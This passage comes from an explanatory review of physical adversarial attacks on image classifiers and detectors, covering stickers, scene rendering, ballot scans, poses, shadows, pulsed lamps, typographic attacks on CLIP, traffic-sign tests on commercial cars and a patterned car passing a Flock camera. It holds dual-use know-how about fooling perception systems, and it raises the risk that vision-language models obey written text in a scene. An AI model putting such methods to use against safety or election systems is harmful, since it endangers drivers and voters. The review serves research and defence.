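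Image resolution also affects how much an attacker must change each pixel. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained classifiers on the same photographs at four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and measured the average squared change per pixel that an attacker needed to succeed on 90% of pictures. The required change generally fell as the pictures grew. For one network trained to resist attacks, the squared change fell by a factor of about 30, reducing the typical change from 6.6 brightness levels per pixel to 1.2. An object covers fewer pixels as it moves away from the camera, so a physical attacker generally needs a larger change per pixel at greater distances.

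Causing a particular wrong label was only slightly harder than causing any wrong label, and the difference shrank at higher resolutions. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unclear whether these results come from geometry or from the design of the networks.

### The same objects, attacked through pixels and through the scene

Random sets of pixels are a proxy for physical limits. Zeng and colleagues compared pixel attacks with physical ones more directly, using the same rendered objects for both. They took 233 images of 3D models that both AlexNet and ResNet-34 classified correctly, and tried to make each network give any wrong label. The physical attacks changed the surface normals (the direction each point of the surface faces), the illumination, the material, or all three together.

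A neural network that imitates a renderer turned these scene parameters into a picture, so the attacker could follow gradients back to them. To keep the changes hard to see, Zeng and colleagues clipped any change to a pixel of the rendered picture that exceeded 18 levels out of 255. The table gives the success rates and the perceptibility, measured as the root-mean-square colour change per pixel in thousandths of the brightness range.

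| What the attacker changed | Success, ResNet-34 | Perceptibility, ResNet-34 | Success, AlexNet | Perceptibility, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 99.6% | 5.1 | 100% | 5.7 |
| Surface normals | 88.4% | 9.3 | 89.3% | 10.8 |
| Illumination | 14.2% | 29.3 | 29.6% | 25.8 |
| Material | 3.4% | 55.2 | 18.9% | 25.8 |
| All three scene parameters | 94.9% | 16.4 | 94.4% | 18.1 |

An attacker who controlled all the scene parameters fooled ResNet-34 nearly as often as one who controlled the pixels, but had to change the image about three times as much.

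Most of that success came from changes to the surface normals, which were barely realistic as physical changes. The attacker could set two angles for each pixel of a 448-by-448 picture, about 400,000 numbers in total, and each number affected only a small spot. Carving such fine relief into an object would be very hard, and the camera never moved. Illumination and material are closer to what a person could change, but they affect the whole object, so the attacker can't adjust pixels independently.

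The limit on pixel changes also applies to changes caused by lighting. Turning a lamp up or down easily shifts a pixel by more than 18 levels without looking odd, so the 14.2% partly reflects a limit that no real attacker has to obey.

Zeng and colleagues then tried to reproduce the pixel attacks physically. Starting from an image that already fooled the network, they searched for normals, lighting and material that would render to the same image. The search made almost no progress with any of the six optimizer settings they tried. On AlexNet, the reconstructed image kept the wrong label in only 8 cases, and in most of the others the network returned to the correct label. When they instead searched the scene parameters for any image that would fool the network, they succeeded on 94.4% of the objects. Physical scene changes could therefore reproduce almost none of the images found by the pixel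 attack, but they could produce other images that fooled the network.

The direct search did much worse with fewer scene parameters to adjust. Zeng and colleagues used Blender, a more realistic graphics program, for their set-up with only 14 parameters. Pixel attacks fooled AlexNet on 99 of 102 pictures and ResNet-34 on all 102, whereas the physical attacks fooled AlexNet on 14 and ResNet-34 on 6.

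Blender provides no gradients, so the attacker had to estimate them by changing one parameter slightly at a time, and stopped after 500 steps for AlexNet and 200 for ResNet-34. Some of the drop therefore reflects a weak search, and Zeng and colleagues expect that a better optimizer would find more errors. It is hard to guess how many more, because with only 14 numbers to set, there may be few fooling scenes that look almost the same as the original.

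### Lighting and shape without a pixel limit

*Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* criticizes the learned renderer because a network that imitates rendering picks up the style of its training pictures, and its gradients are only as accurate as its training. The paper instead uses a renderer built from equations for light, which can be differentiated exactly. This renderer is also limited, because it assumes matt surfaces, distant light sources and no light bouncing between surfaces.

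This renderer describes lighting with 147 numbers, which can represent only smooth variation in brightness and colour across the surroundings. The limits apply to the scene parameters, not the pixels, so a pixel could change by up to 82% of its range while the picture still looked natural. Changing the light made a ResNet-101 misclassify a T-shirt as a miniskirt and a street sign as a water tower. Adversarial lighting existed even among natural skies described by just three numbers, but it was harder to find.

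Having fewer controls can make the remaining attacks more general. Lighting changes found using five views of an object fooled the classifier from 64.2% of other views. Shape changes found the same way, with more than 10,000 movable surface points, fooled it from only 3.6%. A change of light affects the object from every side, while a search over thousands of points can settle on small dents that matter from only one direction. Lighting attacks also transferred slightly better, fooling four other networks 44% to 81% of the time, compared with 40% to 71% for shape attacks.

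Neither group built and photographed its adversarial scenes, so the comparisons isolate the effect of what the attacker can control but leave out losses from printing and the camera.

### Ballots before and after printing

Two recent studies of ballot readers measured those losses on a large scale. The readers classify a greyscale scan of a bubble, 40 by 50 pixels, as filled in or not. US elections don't yet rely on such models, but some researchers have proposed them. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial bubbles made with white-box attacks under several norms. A panel of six election-security experts chose perturbation budgets at which the changes were too faint to notice.

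The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers on the altered bubbles, first as digital files and then after printing and scanning. SVM is a linear model, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 are convolutional networks, and CaiT is a transformer.

| Classifier | L-infinity: file → print | L1: file → print | L2: file → print |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50% → 58% | 50% → 60% | 50% → 55% |
| VGG-16 | 0% → 100% | 50% → 71% | 0% → 95% |
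| ResNet-20 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 97% | 0% → 99% |
| CaiT | 50% → 54% | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |

An accuracy of 50% is worse than it sounds, because it commonly meant that the model read every bubble as filled, blank or not. That is enough for an attacker who wants to add votes.

Printing and scanning with the same equipment stopped nearly all the attacks on ResNet-20 but almost none of those on CaiT. The classifier therefore partly determines how much a physical step shrinks the set of fooling inputs. The printed test also used a network to clean up the scans before classification, which may have caused some of the attacks to fail.

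L1 attacks, which can concentrate the change in a few pixels, worked best in print against three of the four models. Kamal and colleagues found no simple measure that explained this, though it would fit the idea that bold marks survive printing better than faint ones. Attacks that changed a single pixel had the smallest average error after printing but almost never fooled a model.

Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, ran a similar test with attackers who could only query the classifier. They conclude that printing hurts black-box attacks more than white-box ones, but this doesn't hold for every classifier. On CaiT, printing raised the classifier's accuracy against Square Attack, a black-box method, by 39.6 percentage points, compared with 4 points against a white-box attack with the same budget. However,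 white-box attacks lost less on CaiT than on any other model tested. On VGG-16, the white-box attack lost 100 points and Square Attack lost 50.

One kind of attack worked better on paper than on digital files against six of the eight classifiers. The attacker trained a substitute model on the target's answers, ran an L1 attack on the substitute, and used the results on the target. ResNet-20's accuracy was 94% on the digital files and 60% after printing. The attack probably worked better on paper because the attacker had trained the substitute for the physical test on printed and scanned bubbles, so its training data already included the distortions that printing and scanning cause.

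## Errors caused by pose, light and written words without a crafted pattern

Every sticker, texture and ballot mark described so far carried a computed pattern. A physical attacker can also turn an object, shade it or write a word beside it, without altering its surface. These changes take few numbers to describe. A rigid object's pose, for example, takes three numbers for position and three for rotation.

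An attacker who could change only six of an image's 150,528 values would be almost powerless. Under the rule of Godfrey and colleagues, this attacker would need about 25,000 times the L-infinity budget of an attacker who could change every value. To match a budget of 4/255, the six values would have to change by nearly 400 times the full brightness range.

Changing a single pose parameter can change many pixels by a large amount. For example, shifting a striped row of four pixels, (0, 1, 0, 1), one pixel to the right gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which changes every pixel by the full range. Turning an object has a similar effect on the pixels it covers. The images an attacker can produce by turning an object therefore extend far outside any small norm ball, and a rule about small linear changes doesn't describe them. Only experiments can show how often a classifier gets them wrong.

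### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, ran such an experiment with a computer-graphics renderer. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, including 20 vehicles, a traffic light, an umbrella and a cat. As a check, they rendered each object from 36 ordinary upright views. Inception v3 labelled 83% of these correctly, which is higher than its accuracy on ImageNet's own photographs, so poor rendering can't explain much of the error that followed.

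They then placed each object against a plain grey background in three million random poses, a million at each of three light levels. Every rotation was equally likely, and the object's distance varied, but its centre always stayed in the frame. For the median object, Inception v3 labelled 3.09% of the images correctly. Accuracy ranged from 0.3% for a jeep to 50% for the umbrella. Across all the objects, the wrong answers included 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

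An attacker who wants a particular wrong label has to search for a pose that produces it. Alcorn and colleagues tried this for the 50 most common wrong labels of each object. For the median pair of object and label, random search succeeded in 78% of attempts and gradient search in 92%. The gradient search estimated the gradient by changing each pose parameter slightly. These were the easiest labels to reach, so the rates would be lower for an arbitrary target.

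Small movements could also cause errors. The researchers picked poses at random from those the network had labelled correctly, then changed one parameter at a time. A turn of 8 to 10 degrees or a sideways shift of 2 pixels was typically enough. Many of these random poses were probably already close to ones the network mislabelled, though, so a bus seen from a standard angle may tolerate larger movements.

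To test whether errors transfer between networks, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses per object that Inception v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. But AlexNet also misclassifies 99.7% of random poses, so its high error rate here is little evidence of transfer. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception v3 only 10% of the time, and ResNet-50 only 28%.

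On 13 objects that the detector YOLOv3 recognizes well in ordinary poses, it was wrong on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception v3, but on only 19% of the poses that Inception v3 had labelled correctly. The two models learned from different sets of photographs, yet they evidently share a weakness to unusual poses.

### Are these poses realistic?

The 97% figure is a poor estimate of how often these errors would occur with a camera on a real road. Uniform sampling gives an upside-down bus as much weight as an upright one, although upside-down buses are rare on roads. Some poses are also ambiguous, such as a street sign seen edge-on, which looks like a thin line. Others leave the object tiny or partly outside the picture. Alcorn and colleagues describe many of the misclassified images as recognizable to people, but they also consider labeling an object in any arbitrary pose an ill-posed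 task.

Distance and cropping can't explain all of the errors. In the same sampling, Inception v3 was wrong on only 4% to 5% of the images of three soccer balls. It was wrong on about half the images of a volleyball and a ping-pong ball, often with a reasonable guess such as "billiard ball". A ball looks much the same from every side, so the contrast with the jeep suggests that rotation is a large part of the problem.

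Such poses also occur in real photographs. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception v3 had misclassified, and posed their 3D models to match. Where the photographs showed unusual poses, the network also misclassified 98.3% of the matching renders.

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, dealt with the objection more directly by limiting the camera to viewpoints from which people should still recognize the object. They used 100 new 3D models and reconstructed each one from pictures with a neural radiance field, a network that learns to render a scene from any angle. Their method looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints, because nobody can hold a real camera at one exact angle. It chooses a distribution p of viewpoints v to maximize

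E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ · H(p)

Here R(v) is the image rendered from viewpoint v, f is the classifier, y is the correct label and L is the loss. H is the entropy of p, which is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out, and λ sets the weight of this term. Unlike EOT, this method leaves the object unchanged and optimizes the viewpoints. It works as a black-box attack.

The table gives the share of images that two classifiers got wrong.

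| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19% | 21% |
| Random, within the limits | 54% | 48% |
| Drawn from the region the search found | 89% | 82% |
| Centre of that region, seen in the reconstruction | 98% | 92% |
| Centre of that region, seen on the original model | 91% | 88% |

With restricted viewpoints, the networks misclassified about half of the random views, compared with 97% in the work of Alcorn and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the objects and networks differ, but it suggests that extreme poses and distances account for much of the 97%. The restriction made very little difference to an attacker who could choose the viewpoint.

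Dong and colleagues then filmed eight real objects with a phone from near the viewpoint the search had found. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the frames for seven of them, including a school bus, a keyboard and a shoe. The eighth was an orange, which, like a soccer ball, looks much the same from every side, and ResNet-50 labelled it correctly in every frame.

They also published ImageNet-V, a test set of 10,000 rendered pictures from such viewpoints, and ran 40 classifiers on it. Most scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views of the same objects, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large transformer. Larger models generally did better. The search had picked these views to fool ResNet-50, so the scores measure how well bad viewpoints transfer to other classifiers and give little indication of how common such viewpoints are. The newest of these classifiers date from 2022, so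 the results don't show how often the much larger models of 2026 make the same errors.

### Small turns of a flat picture

Nobody would call a photograph ambiguous because it is slightly crooked. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated ImageNet pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 24 pixels out of 299. That leaves the attacker three numbers to choose. They compared several ways of choosing them against a ResNet-50:

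| How the attacker chooses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change | 76.0% |
| One random rotation and shift | 63.4% |
| 200 steps along the gradient | 63.1% |
| The worst of 10 random tries | 47.8% |
| The worst of 775 combinations on a grid | 31.4% |

Following the gradient did no better than a single random guess. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many small peaks, and a gradient search climbs the nearest one and stops. Gradient searches reliably find high losses in pixel space. An attacker with only three numbers to set has less freedom but can try every combination, which partly makes up for the loss.

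The errors also cluster in certain pictures. If every picture had the same 36.6% chance of failing on each random try, accuracy after ten tries would be about 1%. It was actually 47.8%, because some pictures fail easily and others hardly ever do.

Engstrom and colleagues ruled out the loss of corners during rotation as the cause of the errors by first surrounding each picture with a black border wide enough to keep all of it in view. Accuracy under the grid search was then even lower, at 15.4%.

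Training classifiers to withstand small pixel changes helped very little here. On small colour photographs, a network trained this way kept 6% accuracy under the grid search, compared with 3% for an ordinary network. On handwritten digits, the network trained this way kept 1%, compared with 26% for the ordinary one. Dong and colleagues also found that such training didn't give good results on ImageNet-V.

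### Shadows and lamps

A shadow is another change that few numbers can describe. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) cast triangular shadows on traffic signs. The coordinates of the three corners make six numbers, as many as for a pose. Inside the triangle, the simulation multiplies each pixel's lightness by a factor k and leaves its colour unchanged. The researchers usually set k to 0.43, the average in a collection of photographed shadows, so a lightness of 80 falls to about 34.

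They attacked the two sign classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues had used, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. Gradients were again no help, so they used a particle swarm search, which moves many candidate triangular shadows towards the best ones found so far. The classifiers mislabelled 98% of the LISA signs and 90% of the German GTSRB signs, after about 90 and 130 queries on average. With a faint shadow (k = 0.7), the success rates fell to 73% and 67%.

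Drivers often see shadows on signs, and a shadow on a bright sign changes pixel values by far more than Zeng and colleagues allowed in their lighting attacks.

Outdoors, Zhong and colleagues shaded a "speed limit 25" sign with a piece of cardboard and filmed it as they approached. The classifier was wrong in all 220 frames and read "speed limit 35" in 96% of them, so a vote over frames wouldn't have corrected the error. In a dark stairwell lit by a torch, the classifier misread four signs in 95% to 100% of frames. As in the early sticker tests, the networks were small, and people drew the box around the sign by hand in the outdoor video. The attack also needs one strong light source, and the attacker can't choose the wrong label.

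The shadow of a fixed piece of cardboard moves with the sun, so an attacker can choose when the attack works. In a simulation, Zhong and colleagues placed a board so that a "speed limit 30" sign was misread as 80 for about two minutes around 8:30 a.m. It was read correctly a few minutes before and after.

A projector can put a computed pattern on a sign without anyone touching it. *SLAP* (2020) describes projections that stop the object detectors YOLOv3 and Mask-RCNN from finding a stop sign. These projections resemble stickers more than shadows because an optimizer designs the pattern, but the attacker can switch them on for one car and off for the next.

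Other attacks shine light straight into the camera. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) targets high dynamic range (HDR) cameras, which take several exposures of different lengths and merge them into one picture. Merging relies on the light staying steady across the exposures, and a lamp that pulses 120 times a second breaks this condition. One pulse arrives every 8.3 milliseconds, so a 50-millisecond exposure catches about six pulses, while a 0.8-millisecond exposure usually catches none. The camera then has to merge exposures that give inconsistent measurements of the scene's brightness.

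The results varied widely across seven cameras, each 2 metres from a small lamp in a dim room. Half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of the same strength. Several other cameras produced brighter pictures instead.

Most of the apparent darkening in these rates is the absence of the lamp's extra light. On the Wyze camera, median brightness was 68 under the steady light, 9 under the pulses and 11 with no lamp at all. The timing still matters, because the pulses made the Wyze camera switch on its own night lighting in all 10 trials, while steady light and irregular flashing never did. One camera without HDR also produced some much darker frames, so merging exposures can't explain every case.

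Domeke and colleagues also tested the lamp on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a parked car. From 3 metres away, the pulses severely darkened the area around a traffic cone in 23% of frames, and the display stopped showing a planned path. The lamp was off in the comparison trials, so this test can't separate the effect of pulsing from that of ordinary glare. In simulation, the effect was slight in daylight and dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres.

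A better classifier can't recover detail that the camera failed to record, although the system might detect that the picture has gone dark. The attacker can't control which label the classifier outputs.

### What training has reduced

Several of these groups retrained their models on the kind of change that had caused the errors. The table gives the failure rates that Engstrom and colleagues, Alcorn and colleagues, and Zhong and colleagues measured before and after retraining.

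| Test | Added to the training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst rotation and shift on the grid, ImageNet | Random rotations and shifts | 69% | 67% |
| Worst rotation and shift on the grid, ImageNet | The worst of 10 random ones | 69% | 47% |
| Random poses of 30 objects used in training | Misclassified poses of those objects | 99.7% | 6.7% |
| Random poses of 7 new objects of the same kinds | Misclassified poses of the 30 objects | 99.8% | 89.2% |
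| Optimized shadows, LISA-CNN | Random shadows | 98% | 59% |
| Optimized shadows, GTSRB-CNN | Random shadows | 90% | 74% |

On ImageNet, training on random rotations barely helped against an attacker who picks the worst rotation, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76% to 66%. Training on the worst of ten rotations helped far more and did not lower accuracy. Taking a vote over the predictions for several randomly rotated copies of each picture reduced the failure rate further, to 44%.

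After training on strange poses of 30 objects, AlexNet recognized those objects almost perfectly but could hardly recognize a different bus or car in the same poses. Alcorn and colleagues suspect that it learned shortcuts, such as the grey background, and that training on many more 3D models would help. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, have since reported significant gains from training on a wide variety of viewpoints that cause errors.

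### Written words

If a model can read, an attacker can fool it with written words, without searching for a pattern. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures paired with text. It classifies a picture by picking the closest match from a list of written labels. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that a handwritten note saying "iPod", stuck to an apple, made CLIP label the apple an iPod. They call this a typographic attack.

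Text also causes errors in digital images. In an example from the same article, the word "iPod" was placed eight times over a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes a dog classified as a pizza because the picture contained the word "pizza", and a poodle classified as a piggy bank because of some dollar signs.

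Goh and colleagues trace these errors to units inside CLIP that respond to an idea in any form. One unit responds to both pictures of piggy banks and the characters "$$$", so writing the characters has some of the effect of showing the object. Making the toaster patch required an optimizer, but ordinary English words can fool CLIP. These words should also transfer easily to other models, since any model that has learned to read will recognize them.

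The list of labels partly causes these errors. The right answer would be "an apple with a note saying iPod", but CLIP could choose only between "apple" and "iPod". Rewording the labels to allow for the note made these errors much rarer, which suggests that CLIP had detected both the apple and the note.

OpenAI attributed the weakness to training on text and images together. Current vision-language models also learn from both, so they could share the weakness. But they can answer in whole sentences and don't have to pick one label from a list, so a 2021 experiment on CLIP can't show how often they fail.

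A vision-language model that controls a car or a robot could also go wrong by treating words in the scene as an instruction. Teaching it to ignore all written text would prevent this but would make it unfit for driving, which requires obeying signs such as "road closed". The model would instead have to judge whether whoever put up the sign had the authority to do so, which the image may not show.

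## How attacks fare against deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker had the model's weights or could query the model as often as necessary. Somebody who wants to hide a stop sign from a production car usually has neither kind of access. They have to design the pattern on a different model and hope it transfers, and each test means driving a car past the sign. Even a pattern that fools the detector may not change what the car does, because other software tracks and stores its detections before the car acts on them.

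### Realistic street scenes

Patches lose some of their effect even without these obstacles, because real signs stand in shade, at odd angles and far from the camera. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, built a benchmark from 14,651 road signs in street photographs from around the world. Earlier digital tests often pasted a square patch upright into a picture at full brightness. REAP fits the patch to each sign's tilt and then changes every pixel value P of the patch to

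αP + β

with α and β estimated from the brightness of the real sign. If a shaded sign's brightness runs from 0.1 to 0.5, then α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, so white in the patch becomes 0.5 and black becomes 0.1. As a check, the researchers photographed 44 signs with and without a printed patch. The rendered patches differed from the photographed ones by about 11% of the brightness range.

Hingun and colleagues ran existing attacks on three detectors using their REAP benchmark, and the attacks failed on most images. On simpler benchmarks, patches succeed nearly 100% of the time. Success on a synthetic version of the same test also poorly predicted success on REAP. Lighting and patch position mattered most. In the example above, shade leaves the attacker only 40% of the usual contrast, which has about the same effect as a smaller perturbation budget.

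A street photograph shows a sign from one place at one moment, so REAP can't tell whether a car would miss the sign all the way along its approach. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, reconstruct a real place from many photographs, fix one patch to an object in the reconstruction, and render it from any viewpoint they choose. They then map the conditions under which the patch works:

E = {θ : S(θ) = 1}

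Here θ describes the camera's position, direction and lens settings, and S is 1 if the attack succeeds. E is called the patch's operational envelope.

In seven real scenes, success rates in the reconstructions agreed with those in photographs to 99.3%. The usual shortcut, which warps the patch and pastes it into a flat picture, averaged 93.5%. It was seriously wrong for close views from the side, where it predicted high success but the real patch almost never worked.

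Yuan and Zhang then tested patches in 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, with over 2,400 images per scene. A patch that worked from the view used to design it often failed outside a narrow range around that view. Simulating realistic changes of viewpoint while designing the patch widened the range. Penalties on roughness and unprintable colours mainly affected how smooth and printable the patch was, which is consistent with the near-infrared eyeglass experiments, where they weakened the attack only slightly.

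### Thirty tests on commercial cars

An attacker targeting a commercial car must also fool a recognition model they have never seen. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four recent car models past altered signs. All four came from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car was which.

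They chose the three sign-hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2, the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so the group rebuilt them with advice from their inventors. The rebuilt attacks fooled the original research models about as often as the inventors' versions had, or more often.

The group optimized each attack on two research detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, without access to the cars' software. One car recognizes only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both. The six patterns and five pairs of car and sign give 30 combinations. The group made three runs with each combination at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a parking garage, in afternoon sun, starting about 50 metres from the sign. The cars recognized the unaltered signs every time.

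| Attack | Transfer between research models, as first reported | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign on all three runs, and the rest never did. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. Reported transfer did not predict which attacks would work, since FTE had the best reported transfer and failed every time.

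Three runs give little evidence about any single combination. A pattern that works 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about 6% of the time, so a few of the 28 failures may be due to chance. The low overall success rate is more reliable.

### Signs that the car remembers

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues tested how long the cars kept a sign in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only when they passed its position. An ordinary object tracker drops a hidden object after about three seconds.

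A car with such a memory registers a sign if it detects it even once on the approach. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work every time the car could detect it, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. Suppose the car has five chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Hiding a sign then succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, and showing a false one with probability 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%.

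In general, Wang and colleagues divide the distance d at which the detector normally finds the sign into n equal stretches, and measure the share fᵢ of frames in which the attack hides the sign in each. Their estimate of overall success is

∏ fᵢ^(d/(n·v·t))

where v is the car's speed and t the time the car needs to fix a sign in memory. The exponent is the number of opportunities in each stretch.

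By this formula, a slower car is harder to fool because it gets more opportunities. At 5 miles an hour it gets five times as many as at 25, so an attack with a 33% chance of success at 25 miles an hour would have a 0.4% chance at 5. The attacks may therefore have been less likely to succeed in the rooftop tests than they would be in ordinary driving.

The formula also treats the opportunities as independent. An attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next, so the true success rate could be higher. But it can't be much higher if the attack rarely works over some part of the approach. RP2 hid a stop sign from YOLOv2 in every frame beyond 25 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average was 56.8%, and the formula gives a success rate of 6.6%. If the car remembers the sign after detecting it in a single frame, RP2 can't succeed on more than 10% of approaches,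 even if its misses are clustered.

Wang and colleagues applied the formula to research detectors, using printed stop signs that they filmed outdoors. Averaging their results over the three attacks gives a rough idea of how much transfer and memory each reduce the attacker's success.

| Attacker's knowledge | Average over frames | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Has the detector's weights | 64% | 19% |
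| Has only other models | 39% | 13% |

Memory cuts the success rate to about a third of its previous level in both rows, while losing access to the weights cuts it to about two thirds. The comparison is imperfect because the two rows use different detectors, mostly newer ones in the second. Still, it suggests that memory hinders an attacker more than not knowing the model does. An attacker facing both obstacles has a 13% success rate, and chance could explain the difference between that and the 6.7% on real cars.

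Memory can't explain all the results, though, because the one car without it resisted all six patterns, and the only car that any pattern fooled had memory. An attack on the car without memory may have counted as failed if the stop sign was displayed even briefly before the car reached it, so the lack of memory perhaps made less difference there.

The same memory helps an attacker make a false sign appear. On detectors that SIB wasn't designed for, its false stop signs succeeded 64% of the time by the corresponding formula, compared with 12% for hiding a real one. The group didn't test false signs on the commercial cars, so the 6.7% doesn't measure how often they work there.

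### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A stop sign that the detector misses matters only if the car then fails to stop. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this in simulation in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They filmed printed stop signs from the position of a car in its lane, at distances from 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors missed them. They then ran a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking software, and randomly deleted its sign detections at those rates.

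The car stopped in every run, with all five pairings of attack and detector, at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour. At 30 miles an hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, YOLOv3 still detected a sign altered with SIB in 90% of frames, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake.

The detector-level figures overstate how well the attacks worked. RP2 had the highest success rate against its detector, YOLOv2, at 71% averaged over all distances. But YOLOv2 detected no stop signs beyond 20 metres even without an attack, and the average counts those misses as successes. By the same calculation, an ordinary stop sign with no stickers would score 66%.

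The simulation may have overestimated how well the car keeps track of the sign. It deleted each detection at random, which makes long runs of misses rare. On a road, one bad angle or patch of glare can spoil many frames in a row, making a tracker more likely to lose the sign.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks. They optimized the patterns for the sign sizes that a car's camera would see, and accounted for the car's braking and the rest of its software. The share of runs in which the car failed to stop rose by around 70 percentage points. The earlier patterns had therefore failed largely because their designers had optimized them for an average over frames, few of which determine whether the car stops.

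### Surveillance cameras

Surveillance systems also combine evidence over time. If a patterned shirt hides its wearer in 60% of frames, and the camera takes ten frames a second, the chance of missing the wearer for a whole second is only 0.6%, assuming independent misses. A tracker can usually bridge gaps of less than a second.

Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) warn in their survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, that success per frame can understate or overstate an attack's effect. An attack that makes a tracker swap two people's identities may corrupt a long recording even though the detector still finds both people in every frame. An attack that hides a person from an ordinary camera may achieve little at night, when many systems also use thermal cameras, which may not pick up a printed pattern.

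Some researchers have designed clothing to evade both kinds of camera, and one version lets the wearer switch the effect on by heating the fabric. Dela Cruz and colleagues list distance, differences between cameras and identity errors among the things that tests still cover poorly. Their paper reports no new experiments, so it can't show how often such attacks would defeat a working system.

### Stripes and stereo depth

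Transfer is less of an obstacle if many systems share the same weakness for the same reason. A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in two pictures taken side by side. The nearer the point is, the more it shifts between the pictures:

distance = F · B / shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 0.12 metres apart, a point 12 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between the two images. If the surface there has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 5, 10 and 15 pixels all line up equally well. A system that picks 15 puts the surface at 8 metres, and one that picks 5 puts it at 24.

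Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). A car behind it judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found this weakness in every kind of stereo vision system they tried, including traditional algorithms and AI models. A small pattern in the right place can be enough, and ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same error.

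The university's account gives no success rates, distances or speeds, so the result can't be compared with the 6.7% for signs. The result does show that an attacker may not need to copy the target model, because the ambiguity comes from the geometry of the scene and any system that matches two pictures has to resolve it. The group also developed fixes, including a change to the traditional algorithms that helps them recognize repeated patterns and avoid false matches. Other sensors might also catch the error, but the university describes tests of stereo vision only.

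### A patterned car and a Flock camera

In August 2026, a field test on a Flock Safety roadside camera attracted wide attention. Police across the United States use the company's cameras, which read number plates and record vehicles. Bill Swearingen, a security researcher, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern and had it driven past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The YouTube channel Donut Media helped with the car and filmed the test.

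Swearingen had developed the pattern with a program that repeatedly altered designs and tried them on detection software. He told reporters that he had run about 31 million such tests and that his patterns defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried. According to TechSpot, these detectors include software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. The tests don't establish that the patterns can fool those companies' products, because a finished product may use a retrained model and other sensors. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) nevertheless concludes that they can.

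According to the first reports, the camera recorded the car but failed to classify it as a car. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) pointed out that this was a single test and that Donut Media hadn't yet released its video.

The video showed a more mixed result. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen says the camera saves a picture only when its confidence is 75% or more. The camera still detected the car with its bodywork wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which makes the car unsafe to drive and very easy for a person to spot.

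Neither Carscoops report quotes a response from Flock to the test. The August report gives only the company's general description of its product as able to identify a vehicle by its make, model, colour, body style, damage, roof racks and stickers as well as its plate.

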